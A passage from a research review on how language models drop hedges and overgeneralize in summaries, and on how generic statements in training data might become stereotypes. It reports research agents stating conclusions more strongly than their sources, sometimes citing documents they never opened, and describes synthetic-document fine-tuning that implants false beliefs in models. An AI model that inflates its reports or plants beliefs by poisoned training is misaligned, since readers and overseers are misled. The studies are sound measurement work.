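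Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard, so a summary could count as an overgeneralization even if its broader claim was true. This standard is reasonable when a user has asked only for a summary. But it measures only faithfulness to the text, so a faithful summary of a paper that itself overgeneralizes would not count as an overgeneralization.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models, but researchers have tested newer models on similar tasks. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how certain a claim sounds before and after a model rewrites it. A claim's certainty is different from how many people it covers. If a model rewrites "Some women may be anxious about maths", deleting "may" makes the claim sound more certain, while deleting "some" makes it broader.

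The researchers gave models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and asked them to paraphrase each sentence or rewrite it for a newspaper or a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version sounded more certain. People agreed only weakly with one another, and the model's judgments were closer to their average than a typical person's were. These judgments are therefore more useful for comparing averages than for assessing a single sentence.

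Most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The larger models varied more. These are the percentages of scientific findings that sounded more or less certain after three of them had rewritten the findings as news:

| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so not all models tend to exaggerate. But none of the three models reliably preserved the original certainty. When the researchers told the main models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. Increases and decreases became about equally common, which removed the overall bias but left many individual sentences wrong.

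Belem and colleagues also tested whether models supported the scientific claims and found almost no relation between a model's support for a claim and whether it made the claim sound more certain. So if a model's summary turns "women may be more anxious about maths" into "women are more anxious about maths", we can't infer that the model already supported the second claim.

Users increasingly ask models to search for sources and write a report, which gives the models more chances to drop qualifications. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that do this in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and counterevidence. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was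 materially stronger or broader than the evidence allowed. On one set of questions, 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93 percent of Gemini Deep Research's.

The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Still, the differences between systems are large. Claude models did best in the 2025 study but did worse than OpenAI's here, so results for one generation of models and one task may not hold for others.

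Many of the systems' errors may have come from not reading the sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent, relying otherwise on what the search tool returned. The researchers therefore gave both models the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. These are the percentages of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

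| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

Instructions helped most when the model had the text it needed to follow them. Unlike the accuracy instruction in 2025, they didn't backfire, perhaps because they described the problem more precisely or because the models were better.

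Models can also be too cautious. *CalBrief* (2026), a small pilot with 96 takeaways from scientific papers, found that a structured method for judging the strength of evidence consistently understated it. The same models did better when asked directly. Adding "some" or "may" everywhere would prevent overgeneralization but would also misreport well-supported findings.

### How people and models rate a generic finding

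A model might replace a qualified finding with a generic because it treats the generic as equally well supported. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models rate the two. They showed each of 432 people 18 findings from psychology and medicine: six as generics, six in the past tense, and six hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Across participants, every finding appeared in all three forms. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

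People and models rated each finding from 1 to 5 for generalizability, from applying "only to the people studied" to applying to "all people", and for credibility. This table shows how ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople, meaning participants without a postgraduate degree:

| Group | Generalizability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
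| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople thus read the generics more broadly than the relevant experts did, and both models read them more broadly still. The gap between ChatGPT-5's and laypeople's credibility ratings is especially large for a five-point scale. Some of it may be justified, because statins do reduce the risk of heart attacks, and DeepSeek often supported its ratings with related research that most laypeople wouldn't know. The 50 responses from each model are repeated samples from one system, so they are weak evidence of how much models in general vary.

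Hedging lowered generalizability ratings by 0.30 points on average across all groups, and it affected the models about as much as laypeople. The past tense had less effect on the models. Laypeople rated past-tense findings as somewhat less generalizable than generics, and experts lowered their ratings much more, but the models lowered theirs less than laypeople did, if at all. A model that rates "the musicians held" and "musicians hold" as similar in scope may be less likely to keep the past tense in a summary.

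The researchers also asked which wording would best report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. These are the percentages who chose each option, leaving out people who had no preference:

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6 | 52 | 4 |
| "This study suggests that…" | 64 | 48 | 56 |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16 | 0 | 40 |

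Most of the remaining people chose "might". ChatGPT-5's explanations often described the generic as clear and easy for non-experts to use, whereas many people called it overconfident. DeepSeek almost never chose the generic, even though it had given generics the highest generalizability ratings of any group. Rating generics as highly generalizable and preferring to write them are therefore separate tendencies, and a test of only one can miss the other.

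Peters and colleagues count nine of the 18 findings as being about people. Two concern people in general, such as how much they overestimate the effects of gossip, and three concern patients with a particular medical history. Only four are close to claims about social groups. Two of those are about autistic people, one is about musicians and actors, and one is about people who identify with their nation. The researchers don't report separate ratings for these four. The scale also fits them badly, since someone who thinks a finding holds for every autistic person can't tell whether that counts as "all people". The study is good evidence about scientific generics, but a weak basis for predicting how ChatGPT-5 would rate "autistic people spend longer looking at screens" compared with a finding about statins.

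### Writing about one member of a group

A prompt can also include a fact about a person that goes against a stereotype, which may or may not change how the model describes that person. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, asked six open Llama and Qwen models to write short texts about people such as a German who is always on time, a German who isn't, and a German who hates mice. The models wrote either as an ordinary assistant or as one of eleven personas, including a socialist, a conservative and a member of Generation Z.

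Beukeboom's review describes how people tend to use more abstract words for behaviour that fits a stereotype. If models did the same, the punctual German would get the most abstract description. The researchers measured this partly by averaging people's ratings of how concrete each word is, from 1 to 5. For Qwen2.5 72B as an ordinary assistant, the averages were 2.99 for stereotypical traits, 2.93 for their opposites and 2.96 for random traits. Taking on a persona changed the wording of the texts but barely changed how abstract they were.

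Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the models write in a stereotyped way whatever the trait. They mainly compare the models' texts with Reddit posts in which people named a stereotype that was true of them. The posts averaged 3.35 for concreteness, but they were short first-person remarks, while the largest models' texts averaged over 100 tokens, so the difference may reflect the kind of writing more than any attitude to groups. The measure also can't distinguish a generic from a remark about one person. "Girls wear pink dresses" uses very concrete words and would score about the same as "this girl wears a pink dress." The experiment is better evidence that personas don't give models new perspectives than that models overgeneralize.

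### What a model's own hedges mean

A hedge in a summary helps readers only if it carries reliable information. Belem and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Lee and colleagues and by van de Sande and colleagues, in which uncertain wording in a prompt swayed models' judgments of whether something was accurate. They also cite a 2024 comparison by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models came to prefer confident wording after developers trained them on human ratings that penalized uncertainty in answers. If this preference carries over to summaries, models could drop hedges even if their original training text contained no generics.

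Other work examines the hedges that models choose for their own answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses "I think" differently from people but consistently. They sampled several more answers to the same question and checked how many contradicted the original sentence:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ number of extra answers)

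If a model writes "I think the capital is Lyon" and two of ten further answers contradict it, its confidence in that sentence is 0.8. For each hedge that a model used often enough, the researchers averaged the model's confidence over every sentence with that hedge to get the confidence the hedge stands for on that task. Across GPT-5's hedges, this average differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by an average of 0.11 on the same task, but by 0.26 on other tasks. So its hedges didn't have stable meanings across tasks, even when measured against its own confidence.

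The 13 models' hedges mostly kept the same order of confidence from one task to another, but largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether such a model hedges at all is therefore more informative than whether it writes "probably" or "perhaps". These hedges express the model's confidence in its own answers, so they don't show how accurately it passes on another writer's doubts.

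### From summaries to new training text

Dropping qualifications from summaries could eventually affect what models learn about groups. Suppose a model summarizes the study of Belgian students as "women are anxious about maths", a journalist puts that sentence in an article, and the article ends up in a later model's training data. The later model could then be more likely to write the same generic when it summarizes another study. Each time this happened, the training data would gain generics that no researcher had written.

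The evidence is strongest for the first step, since several experiments show models stating conclusions more broadly or with more certainty than their sources do. Some evidence also suggests that readers would notice the difference, because people rated generics as more generalizable than past-tense or hedged versions of the same findings. But they rated isolated sentences in a survey, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone's beliefs about a group changed.

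None of these studies tracked whether a model's summary was published and then used to train another model. A generic statement in the summary would have to get past an editor and then the developers' filters. Any effect it had would also depend on the other text about women and maths in the training data, including the original paper. Whether training on it would change a model's behaviour is a separate question, which experiments on hedges in training data address more directly.

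Belem and colleagues tested a shorter version of the loop, without any training, by having models paraphrase their own output five times. Most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase for the scientific findings, but it built up over several rounds for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. If each round had given every sentence a 20 percent chance of becoming permanently more certain, the figure after five would have been about 67 percent. This suggests that some sentences are less likely to change than others, or that later rounds sometimes reverse the change.

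The loss of hedges might level off in the same way in a loop through training, because eventually there would be none left to remove. But a claim can keep getting broader after that. "Women in this sample were more anxious about maths" can become "women are more anxious about maths" and then "women are bad at maths", and a test that measures only certainty would miss the last change.

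## How could generic sentences in training data become beliefs about a group?

Developers train a base model to predict the next token, so it helps to start with what that task rewards. Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "Zarpies are", of which 80 end in "rude" and 20 in "kind". In fact, only one Zarpie in ten is rude. If the model gives "rude" a probability of q and "kind" the remaining 1 − q, the average surprisal of the last word is

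average surprisal = −0.8 × log₂ q − 0.2 × log₂(1 − q)

| Probability of "rude" | Average surprisal in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (the share of Zarpies who are rude) | 2.69 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 (the share of sentences that say "rude") | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 |

The best value is 0.8. The model learns how often people say that Zarpies are rude, which can be very different from the share of Zarpies who are rude. If a model started with the true share, training would move it toward 0.8. Training doesn't reward exaggerating how often people say this either, since 0.95 does worse than 0.8.

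### What the toy corpus leaves out

A model that gives "rude" a probability of 0.8 after "Zarpies are" may be correctly predicting what writers say, without yet having a false belief about Zarpies. Suppose the corpus also has 1,000 sentences that begin "This Zarpie is", of which 100 end in "rude" and 900 in "kind". The best predictor would then give "rude" a probability of 0.1 after "This Zarpie is", which is consistent with giving it 0.8 after "Zarpies are". Because of reporting bias, real text about individuals rarely reflects so accurately how common a trait is in the group.

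If the corpus has no sentences about individual Zarpies, the training objective doesn't determine what the model should predict about one. A user might still ask, "I'm meeting a Zarpie tomorrow. Will he be rude?" The model has to answer by generalizing, perhaps from the sentences about Zarpies as a group, or from how descriptions of other groups relate to descriptions of their members. Much of the question about generics and stereotypes concerns this generalization, which the arithmetic above doesn't cover.

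The toy corpus also doesn't distinguish between writers. Suppose the 80 unfriendly sentences come from a travel forum and the 20 friendly ones from a Zarpie newspaper. A model that can tell the two sources apart can give "rude" a probability close to 1 on the forum and close to 0 in the newspaper, which reduces the average surprisal from 0.72 bits to almost 0. Training therefore favors predictions that take the writer into account. A chatbot built on this model may then describe Zarpies differently depending on which kind of writer its later training leads it to resemble.

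Finally, the facts may be in a different document. A census report might state that nine in ten Zarpies are polite, and learning this will help a model predict other texts that draw on the census. But the model won't necessarily use the figure when somebody asks about tomorrow's meeting. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) describe many weaknesses of language models as generalizing patterns in text too far or not far enough. A model would make the first mistake by applying the forum's 0.8 to the man at the meeting, and the second by ignoring the census.

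### Three possible routes

A model could get from "Zarpies are rude" to a stereotype in at least three ways, and more than one may happen at once.

The simplest possible mechanism is association, where training makes "rude" and similar words more likely whenever "Zarpie" appears. The grammar of the training sentences would then hardly matter, because "Zarpies are rude", "a rude Zarpie shouted at us" and "it's a myth that Zarpies are rude" all put the two words close together.

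The model might instead learn the generic statement as a fact and apply it to individuals. It would then use the claim in tasks that never mention rudeness, such as advising a hotel on whether to put a Zarpie at the reception desk. It would overgeneralize more if it had learned something closer to "all Zarpies are rude" than to "many Zarpies are rude".

The model might instead learn that "Zarpie" is a label that supports generalizations. If it then read about one Zarpie who hums while cooking, it would expect other Zarpies to hum too, even though it had never read a generic about Zarpies humming. This possibility is the closest to essentialism and to the account that generics signal to children that a category is a real kind, though it doesn't amount to believing that Zarpies are born that way.

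### Tracing bias to the training text

Most research on where models' social biases come from has measured associations. Most developers don't publish their models' training data, but the open model OLMo comes with its full training corpus, Dolma. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared how 220 occupations are associated with gender in Dolma and in OLMo's output. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male words.

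They then gave three versions of OLMo prompts such as "On a typical day, the plumber…" and collected over three million responses. The base model had only the original training. For the second version, the developers had added example answers, and for the third, also pairs of better and worse answers. The numbers show how far each source was from an even split between men and women, in percentage points:

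| Occupations | Training text | Base model | With example answers | With ranked answers too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |
| Average of all 220 | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |

The base model followed the text closely and made the imbalance larger. Further training changed the pattern and sometimes created a new imbalance. The third version, for example, wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Both tuned models still wrote about women less in traditionally male jobs than in others.

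Part of the base model's exaggeration may come from the scoring, because Thaler and colleagues discarded any response that contained both male and female words. If every text had two gendered words, and each were independently male 75 percent of the time, 90 percent of the remaining texts would be male. The real effect is probably smaller, because gendered words in one text usually refer to the same person. The study is also correlational, because the researchers didn't change the corpus and retrain the model. Most of the sentences they counted were presumably about particular plumbers and nurses, so the study shows how a model could acquire a skewed picture of an occupation with little influence from generics.

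To find out how a kind of sentence affects a model, researchers have to change the corpus and retrain, which takes a lot of computing time for a large model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, therefore used a small model that learns from 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by thirteen. One training run takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with over 500 for BERT, a standard older model. When they removed every sentence that a classifier labelled toxic or hateful, about 3.4 percent of the corpus, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell. When they removed the same number of harmless sentences instead, the model lost about as much general ability, but its bias fell much less, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the first result.

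In another version, a larger model rewrote the toxic sentences in inoffensive language while keeping their meaning, but this reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have brought in the larger model's own biases. Another possibility is that a model learns much the same thing about women from "women are hysterical" as from a politer sentence with the same meaning. Trhlik and colleagues also added a copy of each sentence about a man or a woman with the gender reversed. This reduced bias too, whereas duplicating random sentences had only a small effect.

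These experiments are better evidence of cause than any correlation, but they measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose weaknesses an earlier section described. They also didn't separate generics from other sentences. Toxic text probably contains many generics about groups as well as insults aimed at individuals, and removing both can't show which of them affected bias.

### Pretraining or later training?

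Generics in web text can matter only if their effects survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two collections of instructions with example answers, running each combination three times. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping and favouring one's own group, by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

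Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that they overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instructions scored 0.03. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly come from pretraining, and they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But 0.10 is a weak separation, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in their training text. The result also describes the overall pattern of 32 biases, most of which don't involve social groups, so stereotyping could be an exception.

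OLMo's responses about occupations suggest that later training can matter a great deal for social groups. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because later training could change how a model answers when a prompt is obviously about a social group while leaving many of its associations with that group intact. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites several results that fit this explanation. In a 2024 study, models showed little open racial prejudice when a prompt stated someone's race but a lot when the prompt only suggested it through African American English, especially if developers had trained them on human feedback. In another, extra training on people's preferences reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias.

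*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) adapts a method for finding the small sets of units that encode a fact inside a model, and uses it to locate stereotyped relations. Suppressing the units it found reduced stereotyped behaviour, with little effect on the software engineering tasks also tested. This result doesn't show that models store stereotypes as facts, because the method would also find units that merely associate two words.

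### Teaching a model something false

The best evidence that text can give a model something like a belief comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers describe a world in which some claim is true, have a language model write thousands of varied documents set in that world, and train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, including one that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

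They tested how deeply the model held each claim in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether it used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether it kept to the claim when told that its recent training had been false, or when another model argued against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether a simple classifier that had learned to tell true statements from false ones by the model's hidden states labelled the claim true.

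The model did well on all three tests for most of the claims. Putting a claim in the prompt also led the model to use it, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. Directly editing the model's parameters worked badly on every test.

Success depended on how plausible the claim was. Training easily implanted invented recent events, but the model's belief in an inverse cube law of gravity was fragile. It would use that law to solve a physics problem, then correctly identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. For most of the tests, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted about 60 percent of the variation between claims. In a stricter test with a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the implanted falsehoods. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

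None of the 24 claims was a stereotype, so any conclusion about groups is an extrapolation. Claims about an invented group such as the Zarpies should be easy to implant, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts them. For real groups, the model will often assign a higher probability to a familiar stereotype than to an accurate but unfamiliar statement. If more plausible claims about groups are also easier to implant, a little more text could strengthen an existing stereotype, but correcting it would take much more.

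The variety of the documents could also matter for generics. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model still answered direct questions as trained but did much worse on the indirect tasks. By analogy, thousands of nearly identical shop listings that say "girls love pink" might teach a model to complete the phrase without changing what it assumes about a particular girl. The same claim in gift guides, school stories and parenting advice might change those assumptions too.

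In other respects, the experiments don't represent ordinary web text well. The documents about a claim all agreed with one another, and training worked better when they were more consistent. Belief usually appeared after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, each of which reinforced the claim at length. A generic on a web page may be a single sentence that the next page disputes. The claims in the experiments were also definite, such as a temperature of 450°F, whereas "Zarpies are rude" leaves open how many Zarpies are rude. After reading thousands of documents repeating that generic, a model might estimate that 40 percent of Zarpies are rude, or 99 percent, and pass the same tests of belief in either case. Anyone repeating the experiment with generics would therefore also have to ask the model for percentages.

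### A belief about a group of people

One experiment has used this method on an unusual group of people, the users of AI chatbots. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on different descriptions of these users. They wrote about 12,000 documents for each of four versions, using the same 1,625 everyday situations and changing only the users' main motive. Most users wanted to help others in the first version, exploit others in the second, advance their own careers in the third, and simply finish a task in the fourth.

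After training, each model's answers agreed with the description it was trained on, and its estimates of how common the various motives are shifted in the same direction. The models also applied the descriptions to individuals. Given requests written with harmless intentions, the model trained to describe users as exploitative attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of them, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models.

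For requests that could be either innocent or harmful, the researchers sometimes added five earlier requests from the same user, which suggested either good or exploitative purposes. This history made no difference to the suspicious model's rate of suspicion, while in the other models an exploitative history raised the rate by 26 to 29 percentage points compared with a good one. The suspicious model's failure to respond to evidence about the individual comes close to an overgeneralized stereotype.

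The group label also mattered in a trust game. The suspicious model had 10 dollars and could send some of it to another player, who might return part of the proceeds. When the other player had a record of ten fair exchanges, the model sent 7.30 dollars if the player was "a person" and 3.70 dollars if the player used an AI assistant. The model trained on helpful users sent about 8.60 dollars in both cases.

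Association alone doesn't easily explain these results. The researchers trained further models on sad stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault, and these models didn't become suspicious of users, so gloomy vocabulary wasn't enough. A classifier for truth, fitted on the original model, also rated each trained model's own description as truer than the others. Even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the training tokens, the model endorsed the documents' message 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone.

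Kumar and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of generics, because their documents contain sentences like "researchers use literature reviews to mislead funders" but also state that exploitation is the *predominant* goal, which is a claim about how many users have it. The 78 percent may also overstate the model's confidence if the model always gives its best guess. But the same model became less trusting of people in general, including people who weren't in the documents, which might mean that it had learned something broader than a fact about chatbot users.

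Models may be able to learn a belief about a group from text that never states it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on people's reactions picked up the beliefs behind those reactions. In all 30 combinations of model and setting, the models chose the trained belief more often than chance from among beliefs that were equally positive or negative. These beliefs were not about social groups, but a similar effect could occur with beliefs that are. For example, "I crossed the street when I saw the Zarpies" contains no generic, but it makes more sense if the writer thinks Zarpies are dangerous. If models learn beliefs from such sentences, they could still learn stereotypes from a corpus with every generic removed.

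### Common properties and characteristic ones

For a model to learn that a label marks a real kind, it would probably need to distinguish properties that belong to the kind from those that are merely common in it. People do this easily. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, asked 84 Americans to rate 208 generics from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true), and also to rate versions that began with "because they are". These are the average ratings for two of them:

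| Statement | Plain version | "Because they are airplanes" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes have wings | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Airplanes have passengers | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Wings are characteristic of airplanes, while passengers are only common on them. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction from associations between words, because "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" have the same grammar. A similar question arises about essentialism, since someone who accepts "because they are girls, girls like pink" treats the preference as part of what girls are.

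Hu and colleagues measured how similar six older language models' representations of a thing were to their representations of its properties. All six put "airplanes" closer to "have wings" than to "have passengers", but once the researchers controlled for how common each property is, the difference between the two kinds of property nearly vanished. These models had apparently learned little more than which things and properties occur together. GPT-3.5 barely made the distinction after the same control, while GPT-4 made it clearly. Abassy and colleagues tested twelve newer models, and all of them rated properties like laying eggs as more characteristic than merely common ones, although the ratings also rose with a property's prevalence.

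GPT-4's success is good evidence that a system trained largely on text can make the distinction, but weaker evidence about how it does so. The researchers compared representations in the older models but asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions directly, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method. GPT-4 had also received further training on answering questions, and its training data may have included the psychological literature on these examples.

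A model that can draw the distinction for airplanes may still not apply it to social groups as an essentialist would. It could correctly report that people treat liking pink as characteristic of girls and still attribute the preference to the influence of toy shops. But a model that couldn't draw the distinction at all could hardly be essentialist, and by that standard essentialism seems a more realistic worry about current models than it was about GPT-2.

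Training on generics about many groups might also lead a model to generalize readily about a group it had never read about. Nobody has tested this, but one experiment is indirectly relevant. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a small model on documents about many false facts, each with the fact stated in a special field at the start. They then put new false facts in the field. The original model acted on these as its own knowledge 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The model had learned how to treat whatever appeared in that field, in addition to the particular facts. Many generics might teach a model a similar lesson about group labels.

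### Removing sentences and training again

Linguists have developed a method that could separate the three routes. They call it controlled rearing, by analogy with experiments in which biologists control everything a young animal sees. The linguists train one model from scratch on a corpus with one kind of sentence removed, train another on the same corpus with an equal number of other sentences removed instead, and compare the two.

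Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, studied how learners come to avoid mistakes like "Tommy laughed me". One theory is that hearing "Tommy made me laugh" teaches children to avoid the mistake, because a speaker who could have said "laughed me" chose something else. The researchers trained language models on 26 million words of conversation with children, after removing the "made me laugh" sentences for one verb at a time. For comparison, they trained other models with the same number of other sentences containing that verb removed. If the theory applied to language models, those that had never seen "made me laugh" should have given "laughed me" a higher probability than the comparison models did, but they gave it a lower one.

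The competing sentences seem to have made the models more likely to accept the mistake, perhaps because many other verbs allow both forms, as in "she boiled the water" and "she made the water boil". The effect concerns a few verbs in small models, and some verbs had very few sentences to remove (15 for "smile"). But the result suggests that models differ in an important way from children, who, according to Rhodes and colleagues, take note when a speaker says "girls" instead of "kids" or "this girl". A model that doesn't use information about what a writer could have said instead might miss that signal, and "this girl likes pink" might just strengthen its link between girls and pink.

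To apply the method to groups, researchers could write several versions of a corpus about the Zarpies. One would contain generics such as "Zarpies are rude". Another would have sentences about a few named Zarpies who are rude, and a third would deny the generic. In all three, "Zarpie" and "rude" would occur together equally often. The named Zarpies have to be few, because a model that reads about 5,000 different rude Zarpies has good reason to expect the next one to be rude. The three routes predict different results:

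| Comparison | Association | Learned fact | Label that supports generalizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new Zarpie is rude, after generics instead of sentences about individuals | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Chance that a new Zarpie is rude, after denials instead of generics | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Chance that other Zarpies share a new habit seen in one of them, after generics instead of sentences about individuals | Same | Same | Higher |

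The last comparison is the most informative about essentialism, because the habit never appears in the training text. If it came out higher, the researchers could add the question about a Zarpie baby who grows up with another group, to test whether the model also treats the habit as inborn.

Training a small model from scratch gives researchers complete control over its training data, but a model trained on 100 million words may be too weak to answer questions about habits and adopted babies. A large model can answer them, but researchers would have to add the Zarpie documents to all the text it was already trained on. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. Slocum and colleagues found that models began to bring up an implanted claim where it wasn't relevant, though mixing in ordinary web pages and marking the synthetic documents reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger report that fine-tuning on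 a single false fact makes a model worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, which is a problem here because the Zarpies are invented.

With a real group, researchers would have to remove generics from existing text. They could delete generics about women from one copy of a small corpus and, for comparison, delete the same number of sentences linking the same traits to particular women from another copy. They would first need software to find the generics, and any it missed would stay in both copies and make the effect of generics look smaller than it is.

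## Does hedging the training text change what the model says?

"Some women are anxious about maths" is a much weaker claim than "women are anxious about maths". If generics give models exaggerated beliefs about groups, replacing them with hedged sentences might help, but only if the hedge affects what a model learns. No published experiment seems to have tested this by varying the hedges or quantifiers in training text about groups. The closest evidence is about whether models learn more from text that looks reliable, and the two main studies appear to conflict.

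### Kinds of hedge

| Kind | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Some women are anxious about maths | How many women the claim covers |
| Number | 12 percent of women are anxious about maths | The same, but exactly |
| Modal verb | Women might be anxious about maths | How sure the writer is |
| Attribution | The study suggests that women are anxious about maths | Who is responsible for the claim |
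| Report about one person | Anna is anxious about maths | There is no longer a generalization |

The last row replaces the generic instead of weakening it, but a cautious writer might well choose it for the same reason.

Research on "hedges" often covers only part of this table. For example, the word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps", "seem" and "unclear", but no quantifiers or percentages. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) also includes attributions such as "Wikipedia says it's". A result about "might" may therefore not hold for a quantifier such as "some".

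A model could easily lose any of these hedges in training. The group and the trait still appear together, and a user who later asks about the group won't repeat the hedge. Suppose, as a great simplification, that a model's score for "rude" as the next word is a sum:

score for "rude" after "some Zarpies are" = g + h

Here g is the part that comes from "Zarpies" and h is the part that comes from "some". Training on the sentence raises the total, which can happen through a higher g or a higher h. But "some" appears before thousands of other nouns, so a higher h would make the model worse at predicting those sentences. Hardly any other text mentions Zarpies, so raising g has little effect on the model's other predictions. When a user asks what Zarpies are like, the question doesn't contain "some", but the higher g still makes "rude" more likely. To keep the hedge, the model has to learn something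 about the whole phrase "some Zarpies". Real models can do this, but only if it helps them predict the training text.

The hedge's position also matters, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. In "Zarpies are rude, a study suggests", the hedge comes after "rude", so it can't affect the prediction of that word.

A percentage seems to be the hedge a model is most likely to retain. The model has to predict the number during training, and can later give it when asked what share of Zarpies are rude. The number might still not affect its judgment of an individual Zarpie. "Some" is compatible with almost any share, so even a model that retains the word perfectly has learned very little about how many Zarpies are rude.

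"Might" and "I think" also don't reliably mark bad information. Zhou and colleagues examined a popular collection of training text and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers and expressions of certainty with questions. A model trained on such text could learn that "I think" introduces an answer without learning to doubt what follows.

Reports about individuals could teach a model how common a trait is, if it can combine them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on the results of coin flips. Some copies of each model saw a coin with a bias of 0.7, and others saw one with 0.8. Telling these coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single document could reveal the bias. The models weren't very accurate at stating the bias, but those that had seen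 the 0.8 coin gave 0.8 a higher probability than the others did. This difference was enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

But reporting bias would distort such a count for people. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model's word probabilities match real frequencies only if its training text reports events accurately and in their true proportions.

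Some evidence suggests that models can learn what a hedge means if the training text uses it consistently. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models on synthetic text in which special symbols marked claims as confident or uncertain. When a model's own reasoning contained mostly uncertain symbols, its output was less factual, and one model's factual precision score fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Models with more than about 300 million parameters used the symbols informatively.

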